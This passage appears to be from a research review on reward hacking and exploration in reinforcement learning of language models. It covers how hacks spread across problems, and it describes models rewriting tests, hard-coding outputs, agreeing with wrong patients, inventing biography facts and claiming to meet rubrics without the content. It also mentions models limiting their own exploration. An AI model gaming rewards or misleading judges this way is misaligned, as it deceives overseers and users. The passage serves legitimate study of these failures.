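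The update works on log-odds. For problem i and behaviour k, which is either "correct" or "hacking", let Δ(i, k) be how far training has moved the log-odds of k against "other". Leaving out a term that smooths the update over recent steps, the rule is

new Δ(i, k) = Δ(i, k) + ρ × [A(i, k) × Δ(i, k) + b(i, k)],

where ρ follows the learning rate. The term b is the new push from this step's rollouts, and A strengthens or weakens the change that has already built up. A softmax turns the resulting log-odds back into probabilities for the next step.

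Every correct or hacking rollout in the batch contributes to A and b for every problem, including problems that are not in the batch. Its contribution is its advantage multiplied by a learned influence, such as how much a hack on problem 7 affects hacking on problem 300. The 992 problems and two behaviours give 1,984 combinations, and so nearly four million pairs of combinations. To avoid learning a separate number for each pair, the simulator learns a few numbers for the influence each combination exerts and a few for the influence it receives, and calculates the influence for any pair from those.

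In SimHack, one hack found by chance can make hacking more likely on every prompt. This is the main difference from the softmax models in the theory sections, where each strategy on a prompt had its own logit and prompts didn't affect one another.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model and used it to predict the median onset for each of the eight recipes on the 4B model. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. For one recipe, both the prediction error and the difference between groups of real runs were exactly zero. That would happen if its runs never reached the onset, because the researchers then used the final step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9%, which is still less than the typical difference between two groups of five real runs.

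The learned influences also identify the problems from which hacking spreads most. One of the top three is a grid-colouring problem, for which the model's answer returned memorised outputs for three inputs and zero for everything else. In the task with visible examples, such hard-coded answers were much rarer at first than flawed general solutions that happened to pass the examples, but they took over. This is probably because a flawed solution passes the examples only some of the time, whereas a hard-coded one nearly always does. Hard-coding also works the same way on every problem, so reinforcing it on one problem is more likely to help on the next.

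### The order of the problems

Many trainers start with easy problems and move on to hard ones. In SimHack's test-replacement task, hacking began earlier with this order than with many alternatives, which seems to contradict Wong and colleagues' finding that easy problems reduce hacking. The differences in setup are too small to explain the discrepancy, since both studies used 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems, the same loophole and nearly the same training settings.

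Wong and colleagues' easy set left out most of the hard problems, whereas an easy-first ordering keeps them all but saves them for later, when the policy trains on batches made up mostly of problems it can't solve. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct answers are then too rare to compete with a hack once the policy has discovered it.

This competition has to work partly through the parameters that the problems share, because moving an easy problem to an earlier batch doesn't change the advantage of a hack on a hard one. In a mixed batch, correct answers to easy problems strengthen honest solving in general, which may offset the push towards hacking from the hard problems. Training on the easy problems first removes this possible offset by the time the hard problems arrive.

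Whether training settles on the hack may therefore depend more on how many correct answers compete with it when it appears than on the average difficulty of the training set. This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it by changing only the number of correct answers in a batch. Adding some easy problems to the late batches of an easy-first run would test it directly.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to look for better orderings of the training problems. They simulated a set of candidates, then trained the 4B model on four of their own designs that had promising simulated results. The onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings (random, easy problems first, hack-prone problems first and hack-prone problems last). The share of correct answers before the onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

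Nearly doubling the useful length of a run by running some simulations is a good result. But the 96.6% increase is relative to the average of the standard orderings, including easy-first, which leads to early hacking, so the gain over the best of them must be smaller. Reordering also leaves the reward unchanged, so delaying hacking helps mainly if the trainer stops the run before hacking takes over.

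### Number of rollouts and complexity of the loophole

In SimHack's runs, which used 16, 32 or 64 rollouts per prompt, hacking began at an earlier training step when there were more rollouts. With 16 prompts per step, going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt increases the total from 256 to 1,024. By the earlier calculation, this raises the chance of sampling a one-in-a-thousand hack in a given step from 23% to 64%. The result is direct evidence that wider sampling can help a policy find a shortcut. However, a step with 64 rollouts per prompt uses four times as many samples as a step with 16, so hacking that begins at an earlier step has not necessarily begun after fewer total samples.

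A loophole can also be hard to use once the model has found it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, tested this by adding a hint to the prompt for each maths problem. The simplest version gave the correct answer directly, while three others required the model to work it out in one, two or three steps, for example by calculating 3 × 3 + 3 instead of reading 12. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 whether the model solved the problem or used the hint, so using the hint was the more reliable way to earn the reward on problems the model often got wrong.

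Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came close to the maximum reward within a few training steps when the prompt gave the answer directly. Each step added to the hint delayed the hack, but the average reward eventually approached 1.0 in all four versions. Even the three-step hint was probably much easier than most of the maths problems, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if using the loophole took as much skill as doing the task.

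### A few hacking examples before reinforcement learning

Countdown-Code shows how much the strategy that training settles on can depend on the starting policy. Khalifa and colleagues first applied GRPO directly to eight open-weight models. Only two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the loophole, and the other six got better at the game.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on worked examples before reinforcement learning, as many developers do. The examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept every example that passed the test, a common way of filtering such data. About 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 examples, or fewer than 200, were hacks.

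After this fine-tuning, the models still hacked in almost none of their answers. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not hacked before, reached hacking rates of 80–90%. The rate stayed near zero for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

Removing the hacks from the examples kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of hacking near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning. The reward and the loophole were the same in both cases, so fewer than 200 examples determined which strategy this model ended up with.

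Coverage can explain how so few examples have such a large effect. Each training step in this study drew 256 rollouts. If, as a hypothetical example, fine-tuning raised the probability of a hack from one in a million to one in a thousand per rollout, the expected wait for the first hack would fall from about 3,900 steps to about four. An evaluation of a few hundred answers before reinforcement learning could easily miss the hack at either rate. The clean model might also have found the hack in a much longer run, since the hack earns more reward on average than honest attempts.

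The proportion of hacks also mattered. In another test, the researchers kept the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Three small models started hacking sooner with 10% or 20% than with 5%. Llama-3.2-3B ended at a hacking rate of about 80% in every case, but the final rates of the two Qwen models depended on the proportion. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with 5% hacks, compared with roughly 45–52% at the higher proportions.

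The same 3B model had reached a hacking rate of about 60% when it went straight to reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning it first on data that contained some hacks led to less hacking than skipping that step. The other 95% of the examples were correct solutions, which may have made the model good enough at the game for honest answers to compete with hacks. Whether a set of examples protects a model or primes it to hack seems to depend on both how much the hacks encourage hacking and how much the correct solutions improve the model's play.

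Fine-tuning on hacking examples may also determine which hack a model settles on. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the examples, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without them, always changed the target number instead. Both hacks earn full reward, so training can settle on whichever is more common early on. The models also differ in size, so the examples may not be the only cause.

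### A shortcut that earns half marks

In the tasks so far, the shortcut scores as much as a correct answer, but Wong and colleagues also built a task where it scores less. Qwen3-4B answers patients' medical questions, and each patient suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. A second model compares the answer with a physician's. An answer that agrees with the physician's scores 1.0, an incorrect answer that agrees with the patient scores 0.5, and any other answer scores 0.

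The model learned to agree with patients who were wrong, and it increasingly used phrases such as "You're absolutely right", although the reward didn't depend on them. Wong and colleagues call this strategy suboptimal because a correct answer would have earned twice the reward, so it appears at first to be a local optimum.

But the check from the first section uses the model's own honest attempts, and on the standard training questions these initially matched the physician's answer only about 25% of the time. When the patient is wrong, an honest attempt therefore earns about 0.25 on average, while agreeing earns 0.5. Agreeing earns 1.0 when the patient is right, so a policy that always agrees averages 0.75. Agreeing with a wrong patient earns less than a correct answer, but it earns more on average than an honest attempt as long as the model is right less than half the time.

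Training favors agreement even more on hard questions, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels out the size of the reward gap. The lower score for agreeing matters only if at least one answer in the group is correct.

Agreeing with the patient would be a trap in the medical task if the model could learn to answer most of these questions correctly but agreeing stopped it from doing so. If the model lacks the medical knowledge, agreeing earns the most reward it can get. On an easier set of questions, which the model initially answered correctly 56% of the time, honest answers would already earn slightly more reward than agreeing with a patient who is wrong.

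Wong and colleagues' third task, writing short biographies, has a similar ambiguity. The reward combines the number of checkable claims (detail), the share of them that a Wikipedia article supports (correctness) and a quality score. In the version with the loophole, detail counts double. The model learned to fill its biographies with invented dates and names. Its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

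The shortcut again scored higher than honest training but lower than the ideal answer. It earned an average of 2.42, while models trained with equal weights, which did not start inventing facts this way, would have earned at most 1.77 under the same scoring. A biography with 15 correct facts would earn more than either, but a model of this size may not know 15 such facts about each person.

The inventing policy scored slightly higher even when all the parts of the reward counted equally, with 1.46 against at most 1.40 for the models trained on that reward. If this small difference is real, the equal-weight runs settled on fairly honest biographies because they did not explore enough to find a dishonest policy that would have scored better.

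### Two starting policies under one rubric

The results on the medical and biography tasks don't show whether the model could have scored higher without the shortcut. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It trained two starting policies on the same reward, and the one that ended up hacking scored lower.

The models answered open-ended science questions. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, checked each answer against a list of criteria (a rubric), and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge considered met. One of the two policies was first trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate high-scoring answers written by a larger teacher model. The other was first trained by on-policy distillation, in which the student wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher saw the rubric in both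 cases.

Both students then went through reinforcement learning with the rubric reward. The fine-tuned one increasingly asserted that its answers were complete and met the criteria, often without providing the content. The researchers searched for such claims by keyword and had the judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions not to give credit for claims alone. After 600 steps the results were:

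| | After supervised fine-tuning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged for such claims | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Measured reward | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

The distilled student shows that a policy with a higher measured reward existed and that reinforcement learning could reach it from another starting point. No other experiment here shows this as directly for a run that settled on a shortcut, so this experiment is the best candidate for a true trap. There are two reasons to doubt that it is one.

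The shortcut may not score lower than an honest attempt, and on a single answer it can score higher. The judge gave full marks to an answer that only described a physics derivation and included the claim that it "meets the rubric criteria". The distilled student's answer to the same question contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

The averages don't show which strategy scores higher. The fine-tuned student's 0.830 includes the quarter of its answers that were not flagged. Since no answer can score more than 1, the flagged answers must have averaged between about 0.77 and 1.0, a range that includes the distilled student's 0.894. If they averaged 0.95, a policy that made such claims every time would outscore the distilled student, and the fine-tuned run was still moving toward the highest score under a flawed reward. If they averaged 0.80, the run had settled on a strategy that scores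 lower than the distilled student's.

The scores within groups suggest some of each. For 41.2% of the prompts, all eight of the fine-tuned student's answers received full marks, so no answer could have scored higher and the rubric gave no signal to change. On the remaining prompts, the student's average score was about 0.71, which left plenty of room for improvement.

The other doubt is whether the two runs had equal training. Wang and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning settings for both and compared them after the same number of steps, but the preparation was less closely matched. By default, distillation used batches twice as large as fine-tuning and a learning rate three times as high, and the paper doesn't give the length of the preparation for these two runs. The distilled students also started slightly ahead. Before reinforcement learning, under a stricter judge, they scored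 0.642 against 0.606 for the fine-tuned models at the smaller size, and 0.705 against 0.682 at the larger size. Some of the final gap in measured reward may come from this head start.

Fine-tuning on teacher answers doesn't always lead to unsupported claims. In the paper's main comparison, the judge gave no credit for such claims, and the larger model still scored 0.815 after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The distilled version scored 0.829.

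The teacher had been told to maximise the rubric score, so its answers may have included claims of completeness that the student copied and the judge then rewarded. In a separate run, the researchers asked the teacher for a complete answer without mentioning the score, and the student developed a different shortcut. It wrote outlines that listed points to discuss without discussing them. After 896 steps, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of its answers as possible outlines, and regrading lowered its average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

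Like Countdown-Code, these runs suggest that the starting policy influences which shortcut reinforcement learning amplifies. To show that the fine-tuned student was trapped, the researchers would need to sample full answers from it that lack such claims and find that these scored higher than its usual answers. Longer training would then help to distinguish a plateau from a local optimum.

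## Language-model experiments on exploration: what widens the search and what it finds

In the last section's experiments, researchers planted a loophole to see which strategy training would settle on. Most research on exploration in language models instead aims to help a model solve problems that it usually fails. It relies on mathematics and coding tasks with answers that a program can check, a setting called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Much of this work responds to entropy collapse.

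### Why entropy collapses

Suppose that at one point in an answer, the policy gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, for an entropy of about 0.36. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived how a single update changes this entropy. Rewarding a token lowers the entropy if the token's probability is above exp(−entropy), here about 0.70, and raises it if the probability is below that. Penalising a token has the opposite effect. Rewarding a rare token or penalising the common one therefore widens the distribution, and the reverse updates narrow it.

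All four kinds of update happen during training, and their balance depends on whether the policy's most probable tokens are also the better ones, as they often are. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probabilities to correct answers than to wrong ones even before reinforcement learning. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had described the effect in terms of covariance, with entropy falling when high-probability tokens also tend to have high advantages. In the coding example, failures are rarer and worse than the shortcut, so the covariance is positive from the start and entropy falls as the shortcut comes to dominate.

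The covariance explains the direction of the change in entropy better than its size. When Hao and colleagues trained three models with GRPO, the correlation between Cui and colleagues' estimate and the measured change never exceeded 0.05. Hao and colleagues' own formula, which doesn't assume that all prompts in a batch have similar entropy, reached a correlation of about 0.4.

To test the role of rewarded tokens, Jin and colleagues trained only on tokens with positive advantages. Entropy ended at 0.015, compared with 0.018 in an ordinary GRPO run. When they trained only on tokens with negative advantages, entropy ended at 0.88.

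They also found three settings that affect how far entropy falls. The first is clipping, which the next part explains. The second is the number of updates made on each batch of rollouts. Entropy was 0.118 with one update and 0.018 with four. The third is the variety of the training problems. Sets of similar problems mostly led to lower entropy than random sets of the same size.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* that entropy collapsed in almost the same way with one update per batch as with eight. In both cases it started near 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero. In their main experiments, single-update training used a learning rate 2.83 times as high, which may explain why the number of updates seemed to make little difference.

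Entropy can also fall more gradually. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, logged a run in which an agent learned to answer questions using a search tool. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Learning stalled as the rollouts for each prompt became more alike, although nothing crashed and the reward curve could still look acceptable.

Even an entropy of 0.070 nats per token allows many different texts. Over a 500-token answer it adds up to 35 nats, the entropy of a uniform choice among about 10¹⁵ texts. The rollouts in such a run can all follow the same strategy without any two being identical word for word.

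### How clipping holds back rare tokens

Clipping limits how far several updates on the same batch can move the policy. For each token, the training system divides the token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. If the token has a positive advantage and this ratio rises above 1 + ε, the token stops contributing to the update. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before it stops contributing, whereas one that starts at 0.9 can rise to 1.

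Clipping therefore mostly affects rare tokens. Hao and colleagues confirmed this by counting the clipped tokens in the first ten steps of a GRPO run. Reinforcing these tokens would usually have widened the distribution. Xu and colleagues likewise found that most tokens clipped at the upper limit would have raised entropy.

A common remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.2. The rare token's probability can then rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 in one batch, and the difference compounds over later batches. If the policy sampled the token in every batch and always received a reward for it, its probability could reach 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22.

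The lower clipping limit stops training from lowering the probability of rare tokens too far when they appear in bad answers. This may be why raising only the upper limit worked better for Jin and colleagues than removing clipping. Entropy was 0.54 with the raised upper limit and 0.07 without clipping.

Verma had less success with the higher limit, which only postponed the collapse. A later version of the agent used Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues that blocks the update for a small share of the tokens with the highest covariance between probability and advantage. Its entropy fell slowly, from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750. Other changes between the versions may have contributed to this result.

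Clipping cannot be the main cause of collapse, because entropy still fell in runs with only one update per batch, where clipping has no effect.

### What higher entropy buys

Cui and colleagues also proposed an equation linking entropy to reward. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives a relation of the same kind under simplifying assumptions:

reward ≈ b − a × exp(entropy),

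where a and b are constants. If a is positive, the policy gains reward by giving up entropy, and the gains end at b − a, when no entropy is left. If this held generally, a policy that kept its entropy could not improve.

Jin and colleagues used an entropy bonus that applied only while entropy was below its level before training, and that grew stronger the longer entropy stayed below it. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level, while accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and ended slightly higher than without the bonus. Across benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy during training ranged from +0.63 for following instructions to −0.89 for coding. The equation relating entropy to accuracy may therefore describe particular runs, but it is not a general law.

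The table compares several of their runs on five mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives *pass@64*, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 64 samples.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Entropy | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
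| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Larger advantages for uncertain tokens | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% |
| Positive advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Negative advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Entropy differs by a factor of 60 between these runs, but average accuracy differs by only about three points. One of the most accurate runs had almost no entropy. The runs with high entropy solved slightly more problems within 64 attempts, which is what wider exploration should achieve. This gain is small, since two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each and solving one more problem on either raises the average by 0.7 points. On coding and instruction-following tasks, which were not part of the training, the higher clipping limit gave a lower pass@64 than ordinary GRPO, and both scored below the untrained model.

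An entropy bonus of constant strength is harder to use. Verma tried several strengths and found none that kept entropy in a useful range. If the bonus was too weak, entropy still collapsed, and if it was too strong, the model learned to be as uncertain as possible and wrote incoherent text. The pressure towards collapse changed during training, so a strength that worked at one step was too weak or too strong later.

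It is unclear whether entropy bonuses lead to new strategies or only to new wording. Jin and colleagues found that models with higher entropy gave more varied answers, but varied answers can share a strategy. The small gain in pass@64 suggests that some of the variety was useful. A direct answer would require sorting the rollouts by strategy and counting the strategies with and without the bonus. Researchers have done this for other methods, which reward variety between whole answers instead of between tokens.

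### Giving more weight to the best answers

Ordinary training maximises the average reward. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, maximise this quantity instead:

(1 ÷ s) × ln(average of exp(s × reward)).

The number s sets how much the objective favours risk. When s is close to zero, the objective is almost the ordinary average. As s grows, it approaches the highest reward that the policy ever receives. In practice, only the calculation of the advantage changes:

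advantage = (1 ÷ s) × [exp(s × reward) ÷ (group average of exp(s × reward)) − 1].

Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0. With s = 2, the value the researchers recommend, a single correct answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of +2.14, compared with +0.94 under the ordinary objective without dividing by the standard deviation. If 15 of the 16 are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +0.03 instead of +0.06. Training therefore concentrates on problems the policy rarely solves.

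Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on a choice among 100 actions. The policy started concentrated on an action worth 0.6, while a distant action was worth 1.0. With s below 4 the policy stayed at 0.6, and with s of 4 or more it reached 1.0. The researchers call the starting point a local optimum. If each action has its own logit, as in their theory, it is a plateau as this report uses the term, and the ordinary policy would eventually leave it.

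The same thing happens in the coding example, but only at a high s. With exact gradients, the shortcut still scores above average when s is below about 11.5. At s = 12, the intended solution gains probability from the first step, instead of first falling to 0.00005. However, Jiang and colleagues prove that raising s beyond some point slows the progress of the best action. In real training, no value of s can reinforce an intended solution that is missing from the rollouts.

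The gains on mathematics problems were smaller. Averaged over six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 28.6% of problems on the first attempt after risk-seeking training on one dataset, compared with 26.6% after GRPO. With 32 attempts, it solved 48.3%, compared with 45.3%. Some problems went from never being solved to being solved occasionally, while a few that the model always solved after GRPO were solved slightly less often.

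For three of the five models, the untrained model solved more problems than the GRPO-trained one when both had more than 256 attempts, but risk-seeking training removed that disadvantage. For the other two, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the risk-seeking model also did no better than the untrained one when given many attempts. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy for these two was too far from the starting policy.

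*LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) changes the objective differently. It sets a target probability for each answer, equal to its old probability multiplied by an exponential function of its advantage, and stops raising the answer's probability once it reaches the target. In a test with 50 actions and three separate groups of good ones, GRPO concentrated on a single action, while LAD kept all three groups. The researchers added a KL penalty that gave both methods the same optimal policy in theory, so the difference came from how training approached that policy. LAD also raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.3% to 40.1%.

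### Measuring novelty with the model's own representations

A novelty bonus for text needs a way to tell which answers are similar. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) use the language model's hidden states for this. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that the model computes at each token and uses to predict the next one. The researchers average the last-layer hidden states over an answer and compress the result to a vector h of 512 numbers. Answers with similar content should have similar vectors.

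For a group of answers to one prompt, they compute the matrix

Σ = λI + (sum of hhᵀ over the group),

where I is the identity matrix and λ a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. Each answer then receives a bonus proportional to hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which is large if its vector points in a direction that few of the other answers share. Suppose 15 of 16 answers have the same vector of length 1 and the last has a vector at right angles to it. With λ = 1, the odd one out scores 0.5 and each of the others about 0.06.

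The bonus improved results most when the model had many attempts. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with the bonus solved as many problems with 80 attempts as a GRPO-trained version did with 256. The GRPO-trained version also did worse than the untrained model when both had many attempts, and the bonus prevented this. On the same problems, a simpler method that gives more weight to unlikely answers did slightly better than the bonus up to 64 attempts and worse beyond that.

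This version of the bonus compares an answer only with others in its group. It doesn't record what the policy tried earlier in training, so a strategy that failed a hundred steps ago counts as new again whenever it becomes rare. The count-based agent was so fast on the combination lock because it kept such a record. The bonus can also reward answers that are unusual but not useful, a text version of the noisy television. Successful answers still earn the task's own reward, which limits the problem as long as the bonus is small.

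### Scoring a set of answers together

Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, score several answers as a set. The score is

average reward × (number of different strategies ÷ number of answers).

A second language model sorts all the rollouts for a prompt by reasoning strategy, with instructions to ignore tone and phrasing. The training system then forms many overlapping sets from these rollouts. A rollout's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets.

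This can reinforce an answer that failed. For example, seven of eight rollouts might solve the problem in the same way, while the eighth tries a different strategy and gets it wrong. A set of four familiar solutions scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25, while a set of three familiar solutions and the failed attempt scores 0.75 × 2/4 = 0.375. The failed attempt therefore gets an advantage of about +0.06 and each correct answer about −0.01, whereas GRPO would give the failed attempt −2.65. If the new strategy needs more training before it works, this gives the policy a chance to learn it. A set in which every answer fails scores zero, however varied the answers are.

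Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with this method, with GRPO, and with GRPO plus a bonus for answers in small strategy groups. During training, they counted the different strategies among each prompt's correct answers. The number began to fall after about 200 steps under GRPO, stayed roughly level with the bonus, and rose steadily with the set score. With 32 or more attempts, the untrained model solved more test problems than either GRPO version, while the set-trained model kept improving with further attempts.

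These experiments come closest to showing that a training method can produce more strategies and not just more phrasings. The same kind of judge model supplied the training signal and counted the strategies, so the policy might have learned to write answers that the judge tends to count as different. But pass@k, which doesn't depend on the judge, also improved. The set-trained model's answers also diverged from one another much earlier in the text than the GRPO-trained model's did, which is consistent with the set-trained model choosing between different approaches.

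### Starting partway through a solution

None of these objectives helps if every answer fails in the same way. A trainer who already has a solution can give the model part of it. *POPE* (2026) takes a problem that the starting policy fails and finds a short prefix of a known solution that lets the policy succeed at least once. The model then receives the problem and this prefix, with an instruction to continue from there. Training uses equal numbers of problems with and without prefixes. *POPE* reinforces only the model's own successful continuations and never trains it to imitate the known solution.

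Models trained this way gradually learned to solve hard problems without the prefix, including problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had failed to teach them. A calculation shows why this can work. Suppose the model finds the right opening in one of 100 attempts and then completes the solution in one of 100, so it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If practice with the prefix raises the second probability to one half, the model succeeds without the prefix once in 200 attempts. The chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts rises from 0.16% to about 8%, and ordinary training can then continue without the prefix.

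Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, used known solutions in another way, averaging a reinforcement learning update with a supervised update on worked solutions at every step. Of the methods they tried that used one solution per problem, this one had the best pass@32 at every stage of pretraining, but lower first-attempt accuracy. They also cite a warning from Limozin and colleagues (2026) that several methods of mixing expert answers into reinforcement learning looked good because researchers had compared them with weak baselines. When implemented correctly, ordinary supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning could match or beat these methods.

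### Whether training finds anything new

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. The best-known paper defending the second view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that prolonged training expands what a model can solve.

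Much of the argument is about pass@k, the chance of getting at least one correct answer in k attempts, averaged over a benchmark's problems. At k = 1, it is ordinary accuracy, and at large k it is closer to a measure of coverage.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 has risen from 6% to 45%, but pass@256 has fallen from over 99% to 50%. The sceptics' evidence is a similar pattern they call *sharpening*, where training improves pass@1 but not pass@k at large k. Jiang et al. and Orney et al. found the same pattern in their GRPO runs, although their own methods reduced it.

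A high pass@k doesn't always mean that the model can reason its way to the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses uniformly at random has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A real model's guesses are not uniform, so its chance may be higher or lower, but when k is this high, a model's score before RL training can include lucky guesses that the training eliminates.

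*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) presents stronger evidence that training can teach a model to solve new problems. It introduces DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems that includes whole families the starting model never solved, even in many attempts. During reinforcement learning, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then rose abruptly as the model reached near-perfect accuracy.

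The training curve would show the same plateau if the model already solved the problems at some very low rate. Zero successes in 1,000 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, and a training run can easily draw over 100,000 rollouts. The result therefore doesn't prove that the model had no chance of producing the solutions before training, but it does show that failing every attempt in an evaluation is a poor reason to assume that training will fail.

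Bansal and colleagues asked whether sharpening comes from reinforcement learning itself or from the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes it. They pretrained a model with one billion parameters and applied different kinds of training to versions saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school mathematics from about 2% to 18%. That figure excludes failed runs, which occurred at some of these early stages. Direct reinforcement learning improved both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning improved pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

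They conclude that the earlier fine-tuning causes the sharpening. But from about 10 billion tokens onward, both routes ended at about the same pass@32. On the route with earlier fine-tuning, that step had already provided most of the gain, so reinforcement learning had less left to add. The researchers also sampled at most 32 answers per problem, whereas the untrained models in Jiang and colleagues' study overtook GRPO only beyond 256 answers. Part of the improvement may come from learning the expected format, since the untrained model needed eight worked examples in its prompt and the trained ones needed none.

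In the same study, models that solved more problems before reinforcement learning also solved more after it. On harder mathematics, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning far more than making the model four times larger did. More rollouts per prompt didn't change the final result.

Both sides can therefore be partly right. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, but in practice training can reinforce a solution only if the policy samples it often enough. On problems the policy already solves occasionally, GRPO quickly makes some solutions reliable and may lose others. On problems the policy almost never solves, training can produce what looks like a new ability, but only if training runs long enough, or if related problems, prefixes or a different objective make the first successes more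 common.

### Escaping failure and escaping a shortcut

Nearly all of these experiments show a model escaping from failure or from a narrow range of correct solutions. If a model has instead settled on a rewarded shortcut, a new strategy has to do better than the shortcut, not just succeed occasionally. For example, if most answers take a shortcut worth 0.6, ordinary training won't favour honest attempts until their average reward exceeds 0.6. Jiang and colleagues' 100-action test has this structure, but it didn't use a language model. *Exploration Hacking* discusses how a sufficiently capable model might also limit its own exploration during training.

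If the intended solution scores higher, any of these methods could plausibly help, because they make training respond more strongly to rare successes or keep the model making unusual attempts. Their effect is different when the shortcut scores higher, as in the earlier case where the shortcut always earns 1.0 and honest attempts average 0.8 because they fail a fifth of the time. The risk-seeking objective with s = 2 shrinks the shortcut's lead from 0.2 to about 0.09, which weakens the pressure towards the shortcut, but the best policy still takes it every time.

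The set score changes which policy is best. If the judge counts the shortcut and the honest approach as different strategies and each set contains two answers, the policy with the highest expected score makes honest attempts about 44% of the time. Training on this objective would greatly improve a policy that always takes the shortcut, but it would teach an initially honest policy to take the shortcut in more than half of its answers.

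## Language-model experiments on reward design: how the score creates or removes a trap

Most of the exploration methods above keep the task's score unchanged and change how training responds to it. A trainer can also change the score itself. Because this changes which strategy earns the most, it can remove a trap that no amount of exploration would, but it can also create a new one.

### Credit for part of the work

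In the coding example, the shortcut earns 0.6 because it passes some of the tests. Without partial credit, code would earn 1.0 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The intended solution has a probability of 0.001, so about 98% of groups of 16 rollouts would score all zeros and provide no learning signal. On average, the first success would come after about 63 groups. If the probability were one in a million, it would take about 62,500 groups, and most runs would end before then.

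Partial credit helps most when it rewards a real part of the intended solution. The solution in the earlier example needs three independent choices, each of which the model makes in a tenth of its rollouts. If only the full combination scores, rewards differ within 1.6% of groups. If each choice earns a third of a point, they differ within 99%. With exact gradients and separate logits for each choice, the policy takes about 20 time units to reach a 50% chance of making each choice under partial credit, compared with about 230 under all-or-nothing scoring.

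The credit in the coding example works differently because it rewards hard-coding the expected outputs, which is not a step towards a general solution. The model starts learning at once, but it learns the shortcut. With exact gradients, removing the credit for the shortcut cuts the escape time from about 57,000 time units to about 600, because training no longer reinforces the shortcut whenever it scores higher than a failed attempt.

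Verma's practical guide recommends continuous scores, larger groups, filtered prompts and resampling when every rollout in a group scores the same. It also lists shaped rewards combined with a weak KL penalty as a cause of reward hacking, in which the reward holds steady or rises while the text turns into nonsense.

### A wider gap or a better starting policy

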